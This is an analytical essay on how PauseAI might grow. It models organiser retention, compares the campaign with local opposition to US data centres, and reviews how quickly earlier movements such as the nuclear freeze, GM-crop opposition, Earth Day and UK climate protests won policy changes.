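Mobilising people means getting them to turn out for an action, such as a march or a day of calls to legislators, while organising them means training them to lead and to recruit others. The political scientist Hahrie Han compared local chapters of American civic associations for *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) and found that the most active chapters did both. Chapters that only mobilised could draw a crowd, but they had to recruit much of it again for the next action.

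PauseAI has chosen organising as its main route to growth. Chapter leaders are supposed to teach other people the work and help the best of them become leaders in turn, so that growth compounds. Da Rui and Fournes call this recursive organising and trace it to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way.

An invented example shows how strongly the result depends on keeping people. A campaign starts with 100 organisers, and each trains one more every six months. At the end of each period, 30% of those who did the training leave. The first 100 organisers become 200, and 30 then leave, so 170 remain. The number has grown by a factor of 1.7. If *q* is the share who leave, then after *k* periods the campaign has

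*N* = 100 × (2 − *q*)^*k*

After five years, or ten periods, the campaign has about 20,000 organisers. If 60% leave each period, the number grows by a factor of 1.4 each time and reaches about 2,900. Doubling the departure rate therefore leaves the campaign with about a seventh as many organisers.

The example optimistically assumes that everyone trains a replacement before leaving. If the same 30% left before training anyone, the remaining 70 organisers would train 70 more. The factor would be 1.4, and the campaign would again end with about 2,900. If 60% left before training anyone, the campaign would shrink each time and end with about 11.

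For comparison, suppose a campaign that only mobilises also begins with 100 people. Its staff bring in 500 more every six months through advertising and events, and participants recruit no one. If 30% of existing participants leave in each period, the total approaches 1,667 but never passes it, because at that size about 500 people leave each period and the newcomers only replace them.

| Invented campaign, starting with 100 people | After five years if 30% leave every six months | If 60% leave |
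|---|---|---|
| Each organiser trains one more before anyone leaves | About 20,000 | About 2,900 |
| Those who leave go before training anyone | About 2,900 | About 11 |
| Staff bring in 500 people per period, who recruit nobody | About 1,600 | About 830 |

Mobilising is faster at the beginning. With 30% leaving, the mobilising campaign has about 1,290 people after two years, and the organising campaign in the first row has about 835. They are roughly level after two and a half years. A group that expects the decisive vote in 18 months could spend most of its money on turnout, while a group planning for ten years would give up a lot of growth by doing so. The totals also count an organiser, who can run a meeting, the same as someone who answered an advertisement and may only want to march.

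Even in the table's best case, the campaign doubles only about every 7.8 months. To match PauseAI UK's estimated doubling time of seven months, it would have to lose no more than about 19% of its organisers in each period, or train new ones faster. A real campaign could measure its own loss rate by counting how many of January's organisers are still active in July.

In a study of a Dutch peace petition, Dirk Oegema and Bert Klandermans found that the best-connected supporters were the least likely to drop out, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison list. Introducing newcomers to several other members may therefore help to keep them as well as recruit them. PauseAI also tries to give each volunteer a clearly defined task, so that everyone has something to do about a frightening problem.

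### Does concern rise with AI, and does action follow?

PauseAI UK expects to gain many of its recruits as progress in AI pushes more people past their thresholds for worry on Miller's bell curve. A threshold here is the evidence about AI that it takes to worry someone, whereas Granovetter's thresholds are the number of other people who must take part before someone joins.

If the amount of evidence people need before they worry about AI follows a bell curve, exponential growth in AI capabilities doesn't guarantee matching growth in the number of worried people, contrary to the branch's reasoning. Suppose the typical person needs 100 units of evidence, with a standard deviation of 20. At 60 units, about 2% of people are worried. At 80 units it is 16%, at 100 it is 50%, and at 120 it is 84%. The first 20-unit increase multiplies the number of worried people by about seven, the second by about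 three, and the third by about 1.7. Evidence would have to arrive faster and faster to keep concern growing at a constant exponential rate, and even then growth would end when everyone was worried.

The model also assumes that the public sees progress in AI and finds it alarming. But much of that progress happens inside companies or shows up only in technical tests, which may be why the public's views moved less than the experts' in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. Some people may become less worried as AI improves, because they use it every day and nothing terrible has happened to them.

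Concern must then turn into action, and PauseAI UK accepts that this doesn't happen automatically. In a 1987 article on the Dutch peace movement, Klandermans and Oegema described four steps towards taking part. A person has to sympathise with the movement, become the target of an attempt to recruit her, want to take part, and overcome practical barriers such as distance or work. Turnout can therefore be written as

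participants = population × *c* × *a* × *m* × *b*

Here *c* is the share of people who are concerned, *a* is the share of concerned people whom the campaign asks to come, *m* is the share of those asked who want to come, and *b* is the share of those who want to come who manage to.

In a hypothetical city of a million people, 20% are concerned, and the campaign asks 5% of them, or 10,000 people, to march. If a tenth of those asked want to march and half of that tenth manage it, 500 people turn up. If concern doubled to 40% and the other shares stayed the same, the march would double to 1,000. But if the campaign could still ask only 10,000 people, the share asked (*a*) would fall to 2.5% and the march would stay at 500.

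So action grows at the same rate as concern only if a campaign's reach also grows at that rate and the newly worried are as willing and able to march as those who worried earlier. The second condition is doubtful, because the model implies that the newly worried needed more convincing. They may also be worried about different things. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the post by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI.

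Action could also grow faster than concern. Suppose that everyone has five trusted contacts and that worried people are scattered at random. When 20% of the population is worried, a person has a 26% chance that at least two of her contacts are. When 40% is worried, the chance is 66%. Concern has doubled, but the share of people with the encouragement Centola describes has grown two and a half times. Larger marches would also draw in people who join only once enough others have. But worried people tend to know each other, so the effect would be uneven.

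A campaign needs to know at which step it loses potential participants. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (Van Laer, 2017) used data on 2,100 participants and potential participants in a national climate march in Belgium, and found that personal networks and motivation mattered in different ways at different stages. More alarming news about AI might raise motivation, but it would not help a supporter who hasn't been invited or can't afford the train to London.

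PauseAI's growth in mid-2026 seems to have been limited mainly by its capacity to train people. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and da Rui and Fournes wrote that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, though some chapters were coping. They wrote this in an appeal for funds, but if they are right, more public concern would at first only add to the number of people waiting, and the campaign would grow no faster than its existing organisers could train new ones.

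## Why did opposition to data centres grow faster than the campaign for a pause?

PauseAI struggled to train all its applicants, while opposition to data centres grew with no central body to train anyone. Data centres are warehouse-like buildings full of computers, where companies train and run AI systems. By the end of March 2026, residents in 49 US states had formed 833 groups to oppose them, about twice as many as three months earlier. On 3 November, voters sided with the opponents in 40 of 41 local ballots.

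Campaigners for a pause could copy this growth only if its causes also apply to them. They could benefit from it directly if fewer data centres slowed progress in frontier AI.

### Counting groups and blocked projects

Most of the published figures come from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. The AI research firm 10a Labs runs it, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026). Its early report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed at least 142 groups in 24 states. Its count was 396 at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Data Center Watch reported 833 for the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures are in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

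| Period | Groups | Projects that opponents blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the early report | 142 | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | 396 | Over $150 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 833 | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 843 | 45 projects, $68 billion |

The number of groups grew from 396 to 833 in three months, a doubling time of 2.8 months, compared with about seven months for PauseAI UK's marches. At that rate, there would have been about 1,750 groups after another quarter, but the count rose by only ten. Perhaps most places with a proposed data centre already had a group by then. Data Center Watch may also have discovered older groups early in 2026, which would make the earlier growth look faster than it was. It sells its detailed data rather than publishing them, so outsiders can't easily check. A count of groups doesn't show how many people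 belong to them.

The dollar figures include delayed projects that may still open. Of the $64 billion in the early report, opponents had blocked only $18 billion and delayed the other $46 billion. The totals also vary widely from quarter to quarter. Data Center Watch estimated $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 alone, nearly two-thirds of that year's total, which *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) puts at over $150 billion.

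Another count, by Heatmap Pro, includes only cancellations. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that companies cancelled at least $260 billion of projects after sustained local opposition in the first nine months of the year, half of it between July and September. About half of the projects that met such opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because planned investment is disclosed for only about 60% of projects. But some of the cancelled projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or money.

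### What voters decided in November

More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before November, according to Truthout (2026), which doesn't say who counted them. Ballot measures are easier to check. In April, the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia listed only five local measures for the year in *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. By November it had found at least 50, of which 41 were on the ballot on 3 November, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026).

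Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 votes. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and defeated 13 in favour of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*), so news reports are slightly wrong when they say, as they often do, that 40 "passed". The 27 included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were purely advisory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

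In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count about 266,000 votes on local data centre restrictions, with 77% in favour. But these votes were mostly in places where residents had already organised. In a September count that Montminy cites, 31 of 38 measures came from citizens' petitions. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, but in a statewide poll reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and caps of this kind.

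The results also leave out petitions that never reached a vote. In Missouri, campaigners in Joplin collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and a judge ruled that voters in Independence had no right to a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives.

### How a local group works

*How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) is the closest look at the groups. It describes a University of Pittsburgh study in which researchers interviewed 25 participants between July and September. Many had never before tried to influence local government.

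Groups across the study have built much the same system, often from scratch. Members talk privately on the messaging app Signal and keep documents and meeting agendas on Google Drive. They use public records requests to find out what officials and developers have discussed, then share what they find through Facebook groups, videos and podcasts. When a council or zoning board holds a public hearing, they bring their neighbours and challenge the official account. Some also record meetings or photograph sites with drones.

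Totoni and colleagues stress that these tools don't replace trust, which people usually build in person first. Successful groups also expect members to become discouraged and plan for it. Some held karaoke nights so that members wouldn't all hit a low point at once. Such events may reduce the departures that can stop a campaign from growing.

The study covers only people who had become active, so it can't show how often residents tried the same methods and failed. One of its three authors is also a community organiser. But the study does show that beginners could set up a working campaign without waiting for an established organisation. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, a forest protection group, told Engelfried that the speed of the proposals had caught many organisations "flat-footed" and left communities to do the first organising themselves.

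### Five advantages over the campaign for a pause

The most obvious difference is that residents can see how a data centre might harm them. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people in several towns feared having to cut other spending as electricity bills rose. Others worried about noise, pollution and water. In an August poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier the public had been roughly split. PauseAI's main concern is a catastrophe that has not happened, which many people will find harder to picture than a higher bill.

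Residents can also appeal to local officials with the power to block a data centre, since building one often requires a council or county board to rezone land. In many places, voters can challenge that decision themselves. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a $6 billion project needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote on four rezonings. They filed 1,529 in March, and in November voters rejected all four rezonings. The pause campaign has no local official with comparable power to petition. A British council can't stop OpenAI from training a model, and even Parliament can't stop a company that trains its models entirely in the United States.

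Local groups can win something within months, while supporters of an international pause might work for years without a comparable result. Seattle activists began holding public discussions in autumn 2025, before anyone had announced a large data centre there. When news broke in April 2026 that four companies wanted to build at least five, some residents already knew each other and the subject from those meetings. By mid-June Seattle was the largest American city with a moratorium. A six-month or one-year moratorium doesn't settle much, but it gives new members a result to celebrate and time to prepare for the next decision.

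Neighbours are also easier to recruit because many of them already know each other. They meet at schools, churches and residents' associations, so one person may learn of a hearing from several people she trusts. Centola found that this kind of repeated encouragement helps new behaviour spread. Some places also had experienced campaigners. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the opposition to Memphis, where Black-led environmental groups challenged pollution from an xAI data centre. PauseAI's supporters are scattered, and its organisers usually have to create ties between them.

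Fifth, residents who oppose a data centre succeed even if it is built two counties away, whereas a pause campaign fails if a training run moves to another country. A developer facing strong local opposition can often look for another site, so it may lose less by giving way than by fighting for a long time. A company has much more to lose from a pause, because it would be giving up its next model rather than one of many possible sites.

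These two campaigns can't show which advantage matters most, since the data-centre groups have all five. But Totoni and colleagues' interviewees felt they had little effect when lobbying state government, even though they had the same grievances and neighbours as when they lobbied local councils. One compared contacting state government to "shouting out to the void". A nearby official with the power to refuse seems to matter a great deal, though frustrated activists may underestimate their influence.

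The number of groups opposing data centres has also grown partly because there are more projects to oppose. Ohio alone has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and each new proposal gives another set of neighbours a reason to organise. Only a few companies train frontier AI. Their progress may alarm more people, but it doesn't create hundreds of local decisions for them to contest.

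### Does a blocked site slow frontier AI?

Companies need large amounts of computing capacity to train frontier AI, so a shortage of data centres could slow it down. But blocking a site reduces total capacity only if suitable sites are what developers lack. As a simplification,

capacity built = the smallest of (approved sites, available power, available equipment)

Suppose developers hold approved sites for 20 gigawatts (GW) of data centres but can obtain power and transformers for only 12. If opponents block 5 GW, developers still have sites for 15 and can build all 12. If opponents block 10 GW, developers can build only 10. In practice, developers may lose a site's grid connection when the site is blocked, so blocking less than 8 GW could also reduce what they build.

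Shortages of power and equipment are common. They were the main reason analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the AI data centres due to open in the United States in 2026 to be delayed or cancelled (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Many cancelled plans were unlikely to lead to construction anyway, because companies announce far more data centres than they build.

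Construction itself is a better measure. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports a count, from satellite images, of only those buildings where work on the foundations and steel has begun. American developers started building 11.7 GW of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 GW in the third, a fall of 28%. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 10 GW.

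The fall came as local opposition was strengthening, but Cleanview doesn't claim that opposition caused it. Third-quarter starts were still 55% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Developers then started 4.6 GW in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. More than a third of that came from three large buildings, including one for Anthropic and one for Oracle and OpenAI. If those three had started in September, the quarterly fall would have been only 14%. Demand did not weaken either. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) cites the analysts datacenterHawk's figure of 13.5 GW leased in North America in the third quarter, a record.

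There is some evidence that restrictions push construction elsewhere. Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* described development shifting to Louisiana and Texas as builders faced delays over zoning, permits and power in other places. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that Texas Governor Greg Abbott later paused about 1,800 data centres pending audits of their effects on communities, water and the electricity grid. As more places restrict building, developers have fewer good alternatives, and opposition becomes more likely to reduce total construction rather than just move it.

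Cleanview calculates that nine states with 41% of planned American capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Developers started building 38 GW in the past year. If the pauses removed 41% of new construction and none of it moved elsewhere, developers would start about 22 GW in the next year. That would be a severe cut, but 22 GW is still slightly more than the roughly 19 GW they started in the year before last.

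Restrictions also work slowly. Nissley expects most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that state law often protects approved projects from new rules, and that many of the November measures apply only to projects above a certain size or for a limited period. American data centres now have 65 GW of operating capacity and another 58 GW under construction, so the total would nearly double even if no new projects were started.

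Cleanview says that data centres opening now reflect decisions made two years ago. On that schedule, most sites that voters refused in November 2026 would have opened around late 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the refusals will have come too late to reduce its computing capacity much. They could matter more if transformative AI is ten or twenty years away. Even then, a company short of computing capacity could use what it has for training and offer customers less.

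The clearest effect of the opposition so far is on cost. The *National Law Review* article says early market commentary suggests existing data centres and approved sites are becoming more valuable, because it will be harder for competitors to build new ones. Their owners may be able to charge higher rents. Companies are also making concessions. Amazon has promised to improve the environmental rating of its backup generators, and Google will stop requiring local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. These changes may make projects slower and more expensive, but a company that expects enormous profits from AI can pay a lot for a site.

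### From town councils to states, and to Europe

State governments can help or undo local campaigns. They set many of the tax breaks that attract developers, and some can override local rules. Lawsuits can also end local bans. Hill County in Texas withdrew a one-year ban after a developer sued.

Some campaigns have nevertheless reached the state level quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year and proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine fell one House vote short of passing a statewide ban. New York's legislature approved a moratorium in June, and by October Random Lengths News was reporting stalled projects there and in Texas. Slade and colleagues also count at least 47 successful congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium, although their campaign promises may not lead to a federal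 law.

A statewide campaign can be much harder than a local one, as Ohio shows. Campaigners in Wilmington needed about 1,100 signatures, while supporters of a state constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 and missed the July deadline. They now hope to reach the ballot in November 2027. Conserve Ohio, a coalition that helped more than a dozen communities draft local measures, is collecting signatures for a statewide ban. It can build on those local campaigns, but it still has to reach people who don't live near a proposed site.

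The opposition has also spread to Europe. *It's not just the U.S., the movement against data centers is global* describes a protester in Zaragoza, Spain, who said that American opposition had inspired her to join. Spanish groups learned from British activists how to raise money online for court cases, and one is now trying to stop an expansion of Amazon's data centres. A resident of the village of Quart said that 95% had voted against a nearby project in a local referendum. The European Data Centre Monitor, which tracks the opposition, counted more than 70 European projects that authorities had rejected or restricted in the first four months of 2026.

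Activists in Spain, the United States, Africa and Australia share information and tactics, which is useful but much less than an international agreement. Local refusals don't require a government to accept any limit on AI, and companies can look for a country that welcomes them. Companies' shift to such countries looks small so far. InfoCom reports 232 megawatts of new leasing in the Middle East in the third quarter, less than 2% of the North American figure, though the region was growing fastest relative to its size.

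### Are the opponents worried about advanced AI?

Opponents' stated reasons give little sign that fear of advanced AI has driven the movement. Data Center Watch's early report found mainly local concerns, such as utility bills, water, noise and property values. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted Reddit posts against data centres by subject. Energy was the most common subject, another 34% of posts concerned secrecy and community resistance, and 13% concerned political opposition, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a temporary national halt to construction. But Reddit users aren't typical of residents, and people who complain about their bills may also fear superintelligent AI.

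A few of Totoni and colleagues' interviewees did mention superintelligence, but they said executives were "hyping up" the idea to justify construction before there was enough demand. That is almost the opposite of PauseAI's view. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a sales pitch may gladly block a data centre but see no reason for a treaty against building superintelligence.

The difference would matter if companies found a way to satisfy the neighbours. Shortly before the election, President Trump proposed that AI companies pay a "dividend" to affected communities, and he claimed that such deals had already made unpopular projects popular. Truthout points out that he offered no evidence. A company can lower bills, reduce noise or choose another site without slowing its AI research. Researchers could find out how many opponents would be content with such changes by asking whether they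 would accept the same data centre if it were 100 miles away and had no effect on their bills.

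## How quickly have earlier movements changed policy?

Opponents of data centres won quickly because a council or a local vote could decide the matter. Supporters of a pause need national laws and eventually a treaty, so movements that sought such laws or treaties are a better guide to how long they might need. Four of these movements grew very fast: the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops, American environmentalism around the first Earth Day in 1970, and the British climate protests of 2018 and 2019.

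Three of the four movements saw a binding rule within about 18 months of their rapid growth, and each of those three could use an existing law, bill or approval procedure. The fourth, the freeze campaign, wanted two rival governments to stop building nuclear weapons. It waited five years for a binding limit on a single weapon and seven for a treaty.

| | Nuclear freeze, US | GM crops, Europe | Earth Day, US | Climate protests, UK |
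|---|---|---|---|---|
| First organised demand | 1980 | 1980s, with rapid growth from 1996 | September 1969 | August–October 2018 |
| Peak participation | June 1982 | 1996–1999, mostly in small protests | April 1970 | April 2019 (Extinction Rebellion), September 2019 (school strikes) |
| First official concession | By late 1983: milder language and more flexible negotiating terms | 1997: national bans | January 1970: National Environmental Policy Act | May 2019: House of Commons declares a climate emergency |
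| First binding rule | 1985: limit on MX missiles; 1987: missile treaty | 1997: the same national bans | The same act, then the Clean Air Act in December 1970 | June 2019: target of net zero emissions by 2050 |
| Decline | From 1984, though lobbying groups grew until 1986 | No clear date; few field trials remained by 2002 | Early 1970s | From late 2019, and further during the pandemic |

### The nuclear freeze

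In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", according to History News Network. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was easy to understand, and because it applied to the Soviets too, opponents found it harder to call the campaigners un-American.

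Forsberg had a lot to build on. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb had lobbied for limits since 1945, peace organisations such as SANE had survived from earlier campaigns, and the government had had an arms-control agency since 1961. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that protest against nuclear weapons grows when experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help. Supporters of arms control were losing badly by then, after the failure of the SALT II treaty and early talk in the Reagan administration of "prevailing" in a nuclear war. Some politicians were sympathetic from the start. *Henry Richard Maar III's "Freeze!"* (Maar 2022) describes a June 1981 resolution in which Hamilton Fish, a Republican congressman, urged Reagan to propose talks on substantial cuts.

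The nuclear freeze campaign began with local votes. In autumn 1980, districts in western Massachusetts that chose Reagan for president also backed a freeze. Over the next two years, 11 state legislatures and more than 200 city councils endorsed it, along with churches, trade unions and the American Nurses Association, according to *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024). On 12 June 1982, supporters marched to New York's Central Park. Cortright, a peace scholar who took part in the movement, puts the crowd at a million, while the Arms Control Association's review of Maar's book *Freeze!* puts it at about 750,000. More than 18 million people voted on the freeze that year, 60% of them in favour, according to Cortright's summary for the Kroc Institute.

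In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The freeze movement had taken about three years to grow and reach the agenda, the first two steps in the time budget. But the resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected it. Over 15 months, amendments had also lengthened it from 16 lines to 152 and replaced its call for an immediate halt with a request that the president decide "when and how" to pursue one.

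Campaigners did better when they concentrated on particular weapons. The government had planned 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, on mobile launchers across Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, the Mormon church, the Western Shoshone nation and a taxpayers' group joined the peace movement in opposing them, and Congress limited the programme to 50 missiles in 1985. Restricting nuclear testing took longer. The House voted to cut off money for most tests in 1986, but the Senate didn't agree until 1992. Supporters then attached the measure to a spending bill that included $500 million for a project in President Bush's home state of Texas, and he reluctantly signed it, 12 years after Forsberg's call.

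The treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It was closer to what European protesters had demanded than to a freeze, since both countries could keep building other weapons. The protesters had failed to stop NATO from deploying its missiles in 1983. When Cortright met German Green activists in 1987, they were glum and unsure whether the treaty counted as their success.

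Historians disagree about how much of this the movement caused. Cortright's main argument is that Reagan softened his language and promised to negotiate before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so Gorbachev can't explain the change. The timing is good evidence against Gorbachev as the cause, but it doesn't rule out Reagan's wish to be re-elected, pressure from allies or his own dislike of nuclear weapons. The movement may have created some of the electoral pressure. In 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should visit the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

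Historians disagree about how much the Freeze Campaign achieved. The Arms Control Association's reviewer thinks Maar shows that it significantly affected Reagan's policies, yet Maar also holds that Reagan's 1984 landslide did the campaign "irreparable damage". Cortright replies that its most useful victories came later. *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of William Knoblauch's book of the same name, places Knoblauch between these views, since he claims neither that protest forced Reagan into arms control nor that the activists failed.

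Meyer is more cautious than Cortright about what movements win. Officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them, so he looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. He credits the movement with helping to restore arms control in the early 1980s, which gave Gorbachev room for his reforms. But he thinks movements get far less than they demand and shrink once a government seems to be dealing with the problem, sometimes while the problem continues out of sight. After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the number of tests went up because the superpowers moved them underground.

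The evidence for the movement's influence is strongest for the MX missile, where lobbyists could mobilize hundreds of voters from a legislator's district. It is weaker for the 1987 treaty, which also required a willing Soviet leader.

### GM crops and the power to refuse

European activists and Green parties had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, but few people listened. In 1996 the crops began to arrive in Europe, just as the British government admitted that mad cow disease could probably infect people. The cloning of Dolly the sheep became news in February 1997. Neither involved GM food, but both made people more suspicious of what scientists were doing to animals and farming. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

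Campaigners asked governments to ban genetically modified (GM) crops and supermarkets to stop selling them. Several countries imposed bans in 1997. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big supermarkets followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments said they would refuse to approve any new GM crop, which stopped approvals across the European Union. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2001. Most of the protests were small, but the campaigners had allies in power, including Green ministers.

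The approval procedure made this speed possible. A company had to get permission before selling a new GM crop, so a few governments could stop it by refusing. In most of the world, companies don't need that kind of permission to train an AI model, so training continues if governments can't agree about AI.

Campaigners were one of several causes. Mad cow disease had damaged trust in food regulators, and GM food offered shoppers little noticeable benefit. Some economists also point to European farmers and chemical firms that stood to lose from American seeds. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) is nevertheless confident that protest made an important difference. He notes that American biotech companies spent over $140 million on lobbying at home between 1998 and 2003, and that Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

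### Earth Day came after the first law

In September 1969 Senator Gaylord Nelson called for a national day of teaching about the environment. By the usual estimate, 20 million Americans took part on 22 April 1970. They had no single demand, and local organisers chose their own subjects, from smog to pesticides.

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, on 1 January 1970, almost four months before the first Earth Day. Earth Day therefore can't have caused that law, although the concern that drew people to it may have helped to pass the law. The Clean Air Act, which set much tougher limits on pollution, followed on 31 December 1970.

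Congress was ready to act quickly. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a national issue in 1962, and an oil spill off Santa Barbara had shocked the country in January 1969. Federal laws on air pollution dated from 1963 and 1967, and Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee had spent years holding hearings on how to improve them. Most of the work that led to the Clean Air Act was therefore done before Nelson's call, which came 15 months before the act passed.

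The legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian gave much of the credit to competition between Nixon and Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, each of whom wanted to look tougher on pollution. The historian Adam Rome gives more weight to Earth Day, because its thousands of local events trained people who went on to work for the environment. These explanations are compatible, since politicians compete over an issue only if they think voters care about it. Public attention faded within a few years, but the new Environmental Protection Agency and several new campaign groups survived. One of those groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council, later helped win American bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

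### Eight months to a British climate law

Greta Thunberg began her school strike in Stockholm in August 2018, and in October Extinction Rebellion declared its "rebellion" outside the British Parliament. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May. A legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 took effect on 27 June, though Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero by 2025.

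The Climate Change Act of 2008 already contained an emissions target, so ministers needed only a short order to change it. The act had also created an expert committee to advise on targets, and the government asked it about net zero in mid-October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion's first blockades. Some new target was therefore probably coming anyway. This is consistent with Harrison's view that the protests brought the net zero law forward by one to three years. He also thinks they probably contributed to local councils adopting earlier targets.

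The law passed quickly partly because it left most of the cuts to later governments. A pause on training frontier AI would impose its main burden immediately, so companies would have more reason to fight it.

### Ten million marchers and a war five weeks later

A movement can grow enormously and still fail to change the decision it opposes, as the protests against the invasion of Iraq did. On 15 February 2003 more than 10 million people marched in hundreds of cities. President Bush compared them to a focus group, and the invasion began less than five weeks later. Congress had authorised the war the previous October, and American troops were already in the region.

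Cortright believes the protests achieved more than most people think. In his view, they helped keep Germany, Canada and Turkey out of the invasion and deny it UN Security Council approval. Opponents of the war then turned to elections and helped the Democrats win Congress in 2006. Both houses voted for a withdrawal timetable in 2007, but Bush vetoed it. The last troops left in December 2011 under Barack Obama, who had won many activists' support by opposing the war.

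Much of that chain is open to dispute. The withdrawal date came from an agreement that Bush signed in 2008, after the Iraqi government insisted on setting a date. The protest researchers Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas argue that Obama's election demobilised the movement, while Cortright answers that activists had moved from the streets into politics. *Protest and Policy in the Iraq, Nuclear Freeze and Vietnam Peace Movements* (Cortright, 2025) argues more generally that street protest and political work can strengthen each other.

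Even by Cortright's account, the protests failed to prevent the war but helped to end it eight years later. Success that late would be of little use to a campaign trying to stop a training run that could cause irreversible harm.

### Stopping a project, passing a law, agreeing a treaty

Harrison reviewed a wider set of technologies that governments or researchers had restrained, and estimated how much difference protest had made. He defined influence as

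influence = *P*(outcome with protests) − *P*(outcome without protests)

If a treaty had a 60% chance of being adopted with the protests and a 50% chance without them, the protests' influence would be 10 percentage points, but this would not mean that protesters deserved 10% of the credit.

| Type of decision | Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One project | Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard test related to cooling the planet | 30–60 |
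| One project | Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British test | 10–30 |
| National or European policy | Britain's tougher climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| National or European policy | Europe's halt to new GM crops | 30–50 |
| National or European policy | Reagan's move towards a freeze | 20–40 |
| National or European policy | Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National or European policy | Domestic bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
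| National or European policy | Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| National or European policy | Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Treaty | Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Treaty | Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison warns that he spent only two to four hours researching each case and may have missed important factors, though he studied GM crops in more depth elsewhere. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests, which could have biased him. The numbers are one person's judgement, and the range for Sweden is so wide that protest could have been almost irrelevant or fairly important.

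The low figures for treaties are still plausible, because a treaty needs more people to agree. The Harvard researchers paused their test about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, published a letter against it. A university committee could make that decision alone. SPICE ended within about seven months of its announcement, but its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent, so Harrison gives protest less credit in that case.

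National decisions took from months to decades. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, protesters forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the test site closed two years later. German activists had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s. Around 2000, a government that included the Greens decided on a gradual phase-out. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster led her to reinstate the phase-out. Germany's last reactors closed in 2023.

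The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, came 13 years after the first scientific warning in 1974. The United States banned some uses of CFCs within about three years of the warning. A campaign that expects transformative AI within a decade could therefore seek a national law first, even if it thinks only a treaty would be enough.

### Why famous successes mislead

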